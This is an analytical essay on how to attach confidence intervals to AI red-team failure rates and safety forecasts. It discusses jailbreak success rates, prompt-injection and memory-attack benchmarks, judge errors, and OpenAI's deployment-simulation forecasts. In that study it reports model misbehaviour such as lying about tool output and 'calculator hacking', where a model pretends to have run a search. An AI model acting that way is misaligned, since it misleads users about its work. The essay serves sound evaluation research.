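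Berk and Freedman point out that dependence can also be negative, in which case the formula overstates the standard error. This could happen if testers are told to find many kinds of failure and switch topic after every success. Someone who knows only that the prompts were adaptive can't tell whether the interval is too narrow or too wide.

Berk and Freedman are sceptical of statistical corrections for dependence, such as the divisor Kaur applies for families of related prompts, because each works only under further assumptions about the form of the dependence. They would rather repeat the study. For a red-team exercise, this would mean giving the same brief to a second team that has not seen the first team's prompts. If the second team got 30 failures in 400, or 7.5%, the developer would learn that the choice of team affects the failure rate far more than the first interval, 0.55% to 3.24%,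 suggested.

### When a correction can rescue the interval

Hirschauer and colleagues allow exceptions where departures from random sampling are "demonstrably ignorable or adequately corrected for". Correction is easiest when the researcher sets the chances of selection. In stratified sampling, for example, a researcher might randomly draw 10% of one group and 20% of another. Each person sampled then represents 10 people in the first group or 5 in the second, and a modified formula gives the standard error. The selection chances are also known in cluster sampling, where the researcher might draw provinces at random and then residents within them. The standard error is usually larger than for a simple random sample, because people in the same province tend to be alike.

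A convenience sample is harder to correct because the researcher has to estimate the chances of selection afterwards. Hirschauer and colleagues illustrate this with a survey sent to 500 men and 500 women. The 100 men who reply have an average income of 7 units, and the 50 women who reply have an average of 4. The plain average of the replies is 6. Weighting each man by 5 and each woman by 10 gives 5.5, which is the right estimate if sex is the only thing that affects who replies. But income itself may affect who replies, and weighting by sex would not fix that.

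Red-team prompts have this problem in an extreme form. Reweighting the test by topic, so that drugs, harassment and copyright have the same shares as in user traffic, would be enough only if the test prompts on each topic resembled users' messages on it. But testers select prompts within each topic because they expect the model to fail on them, so selection depends on the outcome the test measures. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and Hirschauer and colleagues think this rules out inferential statistics unless the researcher can observe everything that drove the selection. The correction also requires data on the inputs that did not enter the test, which evaluators outside the company rarely have.

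A departure from random sampling can be ignored when selection is unrelated to the quantity being measured. Psychologists have argued about this for years, because most of their subjects are Western students. Zhao reports one side's argument that students are good enough for studying behaviour that is the same everywhere. By the same logic, hand-picked prompts might be adequate for measuring how often a model's server crashes, if crashes don't depend on what the prompt asks, but they are not adequate for measuring a failure rate, which does.

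### How pollsters report opt-in samples

Polling organisations have faced a similar problem since they began to recruit volunteers online. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, used to take a position close to Berk and Freedman's. In a conference talk, Langer (2026) quotes its earlier statement that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

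AAPOR changed its position in 2015 and now lets pollsters publish a measure of precision for a non-random sample if they explain the statistical model behind it. Its guidance (AAPOR, 2016) includes example disclosures for four methods, including the bootstrap and the ordinary margin-of-error formula. Each example states that the interval assumes approximately unbiased estimates and discloses whether anyone checked this. AAPOR calls such checks "quite rare". It also warns that the bootstrap can understate the error, because volunteers may be more alike than the population they are meant to represent.

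The current rule, in AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), still lets pollsters report a measure of precision for a non-random sample under the same conditions. They must describe how the model was specified, how its assumptions were validated and how the measure was calculated. Otherwise, they must state that the sample is non-random, that there is no measure of precision, and what this means for inference. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) repeats the requirement. However, statisticians have not agreed on how to estimate variance for non-random samples, according to the research organisation NORC (2025) in a methods statement for a survey that combined random and non-random samples.

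A red-team report that took the second route might read:

*Our staff wrote these 400 prompts to make the model fail. They are not a random sample of user requests, so we give no margin of error. The failure rate in actual use could be much lower or higher than 1.5%.*

AAPOR's rule is more permissive than Hirschauer and colleagues would like, but few red-team reports could meet its conditions for an interval. A pollster can check a volunteer panel against a census or an election result, but evaluators testing an unreleased model have no outside figure for how often it fails in use.

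### An interval for a fixed list of prompts

None of these objections rules out an interval that describes only how the failure rate varies between runs of the same prompts. The women in the shelter have one answer each, but a language model's responses to the same prompt vary. If an evaluator reruns the same 400 prompts, the failure count may change. This randomness is real, and the evaluator can observe it by repeating the run as many times as they like.

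Hirschauer and colleagues come close to this idea when they discuss a survey of 100 students who happen to be in a classroom. A researcher could assume a random process that is valid for exactly these 100 students, but could then draw no statistical conclusions about any others. A language model's random process does not have to be assumed, because it is part of the program.

Let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i produces a failure, with the model's settings and the judge held constant. The estimand is the mean of these probabilities over the n prompts on the list, written p̄. If the evaluator runs each prompt once, in a separate conversation, the observed failure rate has the variance

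Var = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

The binomial formula assumes that every prompt has the same probability and gives p̄(1 − p̄)/n. To compare them, one can rewrite the sum:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The fixed-prompt variance is therefore at most the binomial variance, and the two are equal only when all the prompts have the same failure probability. The total varies less from run to run as those probabilities become more spread out.

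Here are three lists of 400 prompts, each with a mean failure probability of 1.5%:

| Failure probabilities | Standard error | Failures in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 6 prompts always fail, 394 never do | 0 | always 6 |
| 12 prompts fail half the time, 388 never do | 0.43 points | 3 to 9 in 96% of reruns |
| all 400 prompts fail 1.5% of the time | 0.61 points | 2 to 11 in 96% of reruns |

The difference matters when a developer checks whether a new version of the model is safer. Suppose the new version fails on 2 of the same 400 prompts. If six prompts always made the old version fail, the new version has improved on at least four of them. If instead every prompt had a 1.5% chance of making the old version fail, the old version would fail on 2 or fewer in about 6% of reruns, so the improvement could be luck.

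A single run can't distinguish the three lists, since each can produce 6 failures. An evaluator who has only one response per prompt can still use the ordinary interval of 0.55% to 3.24% for the mean failure probability on these prompts. This interval is cautious because it allows for the largest variance the list could have. Running every prompt twice gives a better estimate of the variance. For each prompt, half the squared difference between the two results (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has an expected value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the same six prompts fail both times, the estimated standard error is zero. If six entirely different prompts fail the second time, 12 prompts have different results in the two runs, and the estimated standard error for one run is √6/400, or 0.61 percentage points.

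More responses narrow the interval further. With m responses per prompt, the variance falls by a factor of m, and with enough responses the evaluator knows the mean failure probability on the list almost exactly. If the developer turns off the model's randomness, one run is enough and there is no interval to compute.

This calculation doesn't require the prompts to resemble deployment inputs or to be a random sample. But the evaluator has to settle the list of prompts before collecting the responses used in the calculation. In an adaptive campaign, testers may keep a prompt because it happened to succeed once, even though it would succeed only one time in ten. To use the fixed-prompt interval, they would have to freeze the list at the end of the campaign and collect fresh responses to it.

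The interval applies only to the prompts tested. It is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same list of prompts, or for checking whether a failure is reproducible. However narrow it is, it can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail for next week's users.

### P-values without a population

Some statisticians accept that the sample was not drawn at random but deny that this makes a P-value meaningless. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, distinguishes decision P-values, which belong to a rule for accepting or rejecting hypotheses with known error rates over many repetitions, from divergence P-values, which describe how far the data lie from what a model predicts. Greenland avoids the word "population" here because data often come from whatever source was available, and that source's connection to the eventual decision may be speculative.

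Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2019), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, take the same view of intervals and other statistical results, which they call "highly unstable local descriptions of relations between assumptions and data". On their account, a P-value is a deduction from a model and an observation. They think generalisation to a larger population has to be scientific rather than statistical, and that a single study rarely justifies it. They are close to Hirschauer and colleagues on this point, but they would still report the numbers. Freedman and Lane (1983) had earlier explored a reading of P-values that does not depend on chance, in *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*.

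The descriptive reading works well for patterns within a test. In the earlier example, all 6 failures came from one template. The probability given there, 1 in 7 million, is also the share of possible arrangements of 6 failures among the 400 prompts in which all 6 fall in a single template. That share is the same however the testers chose the prompts. For the interval on the overall failure rate, the descriptive reading amounts to the compatibility reading.

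### Fisher's hypothetical populations

A more ambitious reply comes from the tradition of R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. Fisher (1922) made a hypothetical population part of the method from the start. He used "specification" to mean choosing the mathematical form of the population from which a sample "is to be regarded as drawn". On this view, the population can be imaginary because it is a model, which the analyst can check against the data. According to *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, Fisher thought the analyst should ask "Of what population is this a random sample?" and could test the adequacy of the answer afterwards.

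Such tests can show, for example, that failures become more common as a campaign goes on, but like the breakdown by template, they provide no information about deployment inputs. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification" than the phrase provides.

Zhao defends a related approach, in which a sample is representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however the researcher obtained it. One argument for this is that random draws do not guarantee balance either. The National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study of mental illness, used a design close to random sampling and still had to adjust its results, because 47.5% of its sample was male, compared with 49.1% of the population. This is a fair objection to accepting only random selection. But a set of prompts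 written to be difficult is deliberately unbalanced, and an evaluator who wanted a balanced set would need to know which features of a prompt affect failure and how common they are in use.

The model-based approach is more convincing when the analyst states exactly which process produced the data. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials*, a study of 14 official guides found by systematic search, treats the guides as products of the way American health authorities write such documents. Its intervals describe that process and assume exchangeability, meaning that the 14 guides do not differ systematically from others the same process would produce. For a red-team test, the matching assumption is that the 400 prompts do not differ systematically from others the same testers would write under the same brief. This is much easier to believe than the assumption that the prompts are a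 random draw from user inputs, and it lets the interval estimate the model's failure rate on more prompts of that kind.

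## The view that the interval describes a defined population of possible prompts

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic (2024) presents statistical methods that assume the questions in an AI test were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions the test could have contained. The estimand is then the model's average score over that super-population. Miller mainly has tests of skill in mind, but the formulas also work for red-teaming if each failure scores 1 and each acceptable response scores 0.

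### Variance between prompts and within them

Miller splits the result on prompt i into two parts, xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the probability that the prompt produces a failure, and εᵢ is the luck of a single response. The variance of the observed failure rate splits in the same way:

Var = [Var(x) + mean of σᵢ²] / n

The second term, where σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ, accounts for randomness in the model's responses. An interval for a fixed list of prompts needs to include only this term. Assuming a super-population adds the first term, which accounts for chance in which prompts ended up in the test.

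Collecting more responses to each prompt shrinks the second term, but only adding prompts can reduce the contribution of the first. The table shows the effect for the three 400-prompt lists compared earlier, assuming each list has the same make-up as its super-population.

| Make-up of the prompts | Standard error, one response each | Standard error, very many responses each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% always fail, the rest never do | 0.61 points | 0.61 points |
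| 3% fail half the time, the rest never do | 0.61 points | 0.43 points |
| all fail 1.5% of the time | 0.61 points | 0 |

Some testers set the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness in its responses. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at zero temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model always gives the answer it was more likely to give before, so the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also change.

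### Clustered and paired standard errors

When prompts come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, Miller treats the groups as the independent draws. For failures, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (k_c − n_c p̂)²]

where group c has n_c prompts and k_c failures, and p̂ is the overall failure rate. If failures pile up in a few groups, the squared terms become large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

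For the earlier example in which all 6 failures come from one of 20 templates, the formula gives a standard error of 1.46 percentage points instead of 0.61. The usual method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −1.4% to 4.4%. The width correctly reflects that the test is much less precise than it looks, but the method needs to be changed because a failure rate can't be negative.

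Miller's other main recommendation is to compare two models prompt by prompt. Suppose model A fails on 20 of 400 prompts and model B on 10. If the models were tested on separate sets of prompts, the interval for the difference of 2.5 percentage points would run from −0.1 to 5.1, which includes zero. If they were tested on the same prompts, and all 10 of B's failures were among A's 20, the paired interval would run from 1.0 to 4.0. Pairing narrows the interval because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

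Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. In one example, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Red-team failures are rarer than wrong answers, so the interesting differences are smaller. HarmBench has 400 prompts, but by the same formula it would take about 1,040 to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1.5% to 0.75%, even if the new version failed only on prompts that the old one also failed on.

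### Corrections since 2024

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The clustered and paired versions also fell short in small samples.

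The shortfall is worse for rare failures than in the simulation, which spread scores evenly between 0 and 100%. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, a test of 100 prompts has a 22% chance of producing no failures. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which implies that the model never fails. At this failure rate, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well near zero. With no failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. With 6 failures in 400, it runs from 0.69% to 3.23%. The exact interval, which they consider too cautious, is slightly wider, at 0.55% to 3.24%. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that includes the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

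In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the clustered methods on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustering, raised this to 85%, which is still below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ.

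Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation between variants, ρ, as 0.74 from a pilot test on other questions. Widening the interval by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the divisor Kaur uses for related prompts, restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. But the correction failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of only 76% for 10 templates. It may therefore also fail for red-team tests that count a prompt as a failure if any of many responses is harmful.

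Some red-team researchers now resample whole groups. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in material a model reads, resamples its 90 cases, keeping each case's prompts together. *MemForm* (2026), which tests attacks on the memory of AI agents, does the same and presents its intervals as describing benchmark variability rather than as formal tests between models.

In *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that a single score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the broader population of similar questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without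 differing significantly on the broader population.

NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is. These models need more assumptions, but they can give narrower intervals and separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. On two reasoning tasks, for example, a group of AI models scored about 83% on average, but results varied more between questions in one task and more between attempts in the other.

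### A threat model as the definition

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a failure rate can estimate something about a population, but they want evaluators to define the population first. This definition, which they call a probabilistic threat model, specifies a distribution of attack goals, criteria for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. The estimand is the probability of success under all three. Without this definition, they argue, comparing two failure rates can be like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

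Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests that they had also run on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each request was meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but many did not. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. A model that answered the two acceptable requests and refused the other eight would have done nothing wrong, but its measured failure rate in this category would be 20%, and a confidence interval around that rate would not reveal the mistake.

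The conditions matter because repeated attempts change the quantity being estimated. One study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival attack on 31%. But it had selected the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own attack, and had used a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this work with 100 requests and 49 sampling settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

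The make-up of the prompts explains how this can happen. All three lists in the table above have a single-try failure rate of 1.5%. With 50 tries per prompt, the share of prompts that fail at least once is 1.5% for the first list, 3% for the second and about 53% for the third. A user who asks once faces the single-try rate, while a persistent attacker faces something closer to the 50-try rate. Both rates are valid, but an interval for one can't be used as an interval for the other, so the evaluator has to decide whose attempts the test represents.

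### Unequal judge errors

Success criteria are useful only if the judge applies them correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Their expected observed rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, while for the second system the figures are 90% and 30%:

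First system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

With 400 prompts per system and these observed rates, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 21 points. More prompts would make the false difference look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system, which few studies do.

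Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example, a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

Even rewording the judge's instructions can greatly change the measured failure rate. Across the 12 versions Zhang tested, DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang also resampled the HarmBench items 1,000 times. In 84% of the resamples, at least two versions differed on whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer, though the safest and least safe of the six models almost never changed places. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study can't show which version is right.

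### Whether anything besides the sample defines the population

Berk and Freedman's criticism that imaginary populations yield imaginary inferences applies to the looser versions of this view. Miller doesn't specify which questions belong to the super-population, and NIST describes its wider universe as questions similar to those in the benchmark. In both cases the sample defines the population, so nobody could check whether the sample represents it. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They argue that averaging over a benchmark's prompts makes sense if the prompts are a random sample from a real-world distribution of interest, but that this is generally not the case because the distribution of interest depends on the use case.

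A population has an independent definition if someone specifies how to generate its members. The 459,800 template-made test cases of HolisticBias are such a population. If an evaluator drew 400 of them at random, the interval would have its nominal coverage for the failure rate on the whole set. The same holds for prompts that a language model writes from fixed instructions, if each prompt is generated independently and the evaluator keeps them all. It no longer holds if the evaluator discards the prompts that the tested model handled well.

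Qiu's experiment worked because the templates and their variants formed a known pool. Qiu could draw from it repeatedly and see how often an interval contained the pool's true score. Nobody can run that check on a super-population of prompts that human testers might have written.

A threat model defines the estimand, but specifying a distribution of attack goals does not make the test prompts a random sample from it. In their analysis of repeated attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues assume random sampling and a perfect judge, and treat departures from either as separate questions of validity. An evaluator could come closer to random sampling by fixing the share of each type of goal in advance, collecting more prompts of each type than the test needs, and choosing among them at random. The interval would then apply to the collected prompts in those shares. Extending it to other attackers'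 prompts would still require an argument that they write similar ones.

This is still an improvement on an interval with no stated estimand, because readers can object to a stated population, for example by saying that it gives too little weight to fraud. A population described only as "prompts like these" has no stated weights to object to.

### A ranking that reverses under another mix

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes only part of the selection problem. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share, but the choice of prompts can still affect the comparison if some prompts are harder for one model than for the other.

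Suppose two models face 200 requests to reproduce copyrighted text and 200 requests for help with cybercrime:

| Type of request | Test prompts | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 200 | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Cybercrime | 200 | 2 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| Total | 400 | 22 (5.5%) | 12 (3%) |

Model B looks safer by 2.5 points. Assume that on each type of request, the prompts that defeat the better model also defeat the worse one. The paired 95% interval is then 0.2 to 4.8 points, so the difference is statistically significant. But suppose that in deployment 10% of the attacks concern copyright and 90% concern cybercrime. If the failure rates within each type stay the same, the overall rates become:

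Model A: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Model B: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.8%

With the second mix of attacks, model A is safer, with half the failure rate of B. If w is the share of copyright requests, A's rate minus B's is 11w − 3 percentage points, so A is safer when w is below about 27%. A test with 4,000 prompts in the original half-and-half mix and the same failure rates would have narrowed the paired interval to between 1.8 and 3.2 points. That would have made a developer who faces the second mix more confident in choosing B, even though A is safer for that developer.

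Rankings on real benchmarks can reverse in the same way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and compares 15 openly available models on part of the collection. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 29.5% of the pairs of models change order. The best model for a simulated English legal chatbot also differed from the best model on a general mix of subjects. These benchmarks test ability, so the percentages may not carry over to safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any score that averages over different types of question.

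Large gaps between models are more robust to the choice of test items than small ones. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared results on benchmark items chosen to favour no family of models with results on random selections of the same size. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of five benchmarks, closely matched models changed places more often than under random selection.

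If one model has a lower failure rate than another on every type of request, its overall rate is also lower however the types are weighted, provided that the prompts within each type are representative. An evaluator can look for this pattern by publishing failures by type, though a test with only 6 failures will rarely have enough of each type to establish it. If the pattern doesn't hold, readers can still use the breakdown to apply their own weights, if they know how often each type of request occurs in use.

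## The view that prompts should be sampled from real use

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can draw test prompts at random from the messages people have sent it. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four GPT-5 models in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

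### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with a model already in service. It deletes everything after the chosen message and has the candidate model write the next reply. For example, if the chosen message is from someone who disliked the old model's recipe and asked for another, the candidate is given the first request and the old model's answer along with the second request.

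An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each known kind, OpenAI gives a judge model fixed instructions and uses the share of replies it flags as the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues track 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion that the user did not ask for, such as inventing the output of a tool. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search.

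The sample leaves out business customers, developers who access the model directly, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It therefore estimates the share of flagged replies in the remaining ChatGPT traffic. That population is narrower than "deployment", but it is real and OpenAI sampled it at random, so Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations does not apply.

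### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses each failure rate of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast. The other uses "challenging prompts", real requests that OpenAI collected because earlier models had failed on them.

Raw failure rates on challenging prompts are useless as forecasts. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, but the judge flagged only 0.039% of its real replies for hate, about 146 times less. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line for each category, using the three earlier models:

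log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on challenging prompts and q is the failure rate in real use. Three models are very few for estimating two parameters, so a developer with data from more models might get better forecasts from challenging prompts.

The table gives some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000. Williams and colleagues had challenging prompts only for disallowed content.

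| Category | No change from GPT-5.2 | Challenging prompts | Deployment simulation | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
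| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation was more accurate than challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It did less well against the assumption of no change, winning in 11 of 20 categories but having a slightly worse average score. The score for a forecast p, when the judge flags K of N replies, is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

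A lower score means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. Common failures affect the average most. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which does the most harm when the true change is small. That is plausible, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

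OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over a wider set of forecasts that also covers GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

### How often it predicted the direction of change

OpenAI's best-known result is that deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, attributes these figures to the GPT-5.4 study, but the paper's table shows that they combine three releases. The percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, counting only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor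 of at least 1.5.

The two methods differed on 5 of those 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all 5. If each method had been equally likely to be right when they differed, the chance of the same method being right all five times would be 1 in 16. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Williams and colleagues count such ties as errors. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

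For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. The advantage is probably real for large changes, but 13 cases are too few to estimate its size.

### Checking a forecast after release

The forum post argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A forecast of the failure rate in deployment can be checked once the model has been in use for a few weeks, whereas a red-team interval is rarely tested against a result that could prove it wrong.

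The GPT-5.4 study shows why the date of the forecast matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods, although each correction weakened their case.

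| Version of the analysis | P-value against no change | P-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues also write that the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered.

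A check after release cannot expose the judge's errors, because the same judge produces both the forecast and the measured rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies. The expected measured rate is 4.5 + 10, or 14.5 per 100,000. A forecast of 14.5 would match this measured rate exactly, although it is nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier reports, but an independent check of these rates would need people to review a random sample of replies, including ones the judge had passed.

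### Sources of forecast error

Two things can spoil a forecast even with a perfect judge. People may send the new model different messages, or the simulation may differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these effects by running the simulation again after the release, this time with messages that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages originally sent to GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers, in simulation, messages sent to itself, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

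r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the truth. The first bracket measures the change in what users send, and the second measures how unrealistic the simulation is. If the change in users' messages doubled the forecast and the unrealistic simulation halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

Lack of realism caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. They concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method until forecasts for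 later models confirm that the change worked.

The factor of 2.5 matters more for the gap between P and Q. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 ones began on 12 March, so this is the error from assuming that users would behave much as they had about six weeks earlier. Even though the two models are similar and were used in the same product, this error is larger than the sampling error for all but the rarest failures.

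Rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in service, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the latest traffic might work better than the long windows they used. They add that OpenAI was changing its standing instructions to the models during these weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

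### What the interval covers

Random sampling justifies an interval only for the share of replies the judge would flag if the candidate model answered every eligible past message under the same simulated conditions. This interval can leave out most of the uncertainty about deployment, as the calculator-hacking forecast shows. Suppose the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from 3 flagged replies in 200,000, which is roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. The exact 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, but the rate measured in deployment was 35.2 per 100,000.

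If each GPT-5.4 forecast came from 200,000 replies, the exact 95% intervals would have contained the rate measured after release in only about 11 of the 20 categories. We would expect 18 or 19 if sampling were the only source of error. So even an interval from a proper random sample of past traffic is much too narrow for the rate in future traffic.

The study's error bars may also be too narrow because they treat replies as independent. One person can contribute many conversations, and someone who wants abusive content will probably ask for it repeatedly. Clustering by user, as Miller does for questions about the same passage, would correct for this. However, OpenAI removes account identifiers before the analysis, which protects users but makes this correction harder.

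A developer could base a wider range on its forecasting record. If 95% of its past forecasts fell within some factor of the measured rate, it could divide and multiply the new forecast by that factor to get the ends of the range. This range would account for changing users and unrealistic simulation to the extent that they affected past releases. It would also assume that the next release will resemble the earlier ones, an assumption that is easy to state and to dispute.

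### Simulating tools

Realism is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead use another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent.

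The researchers measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. Without extra help, the simulations fooled it in 11.6% of cases. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services.

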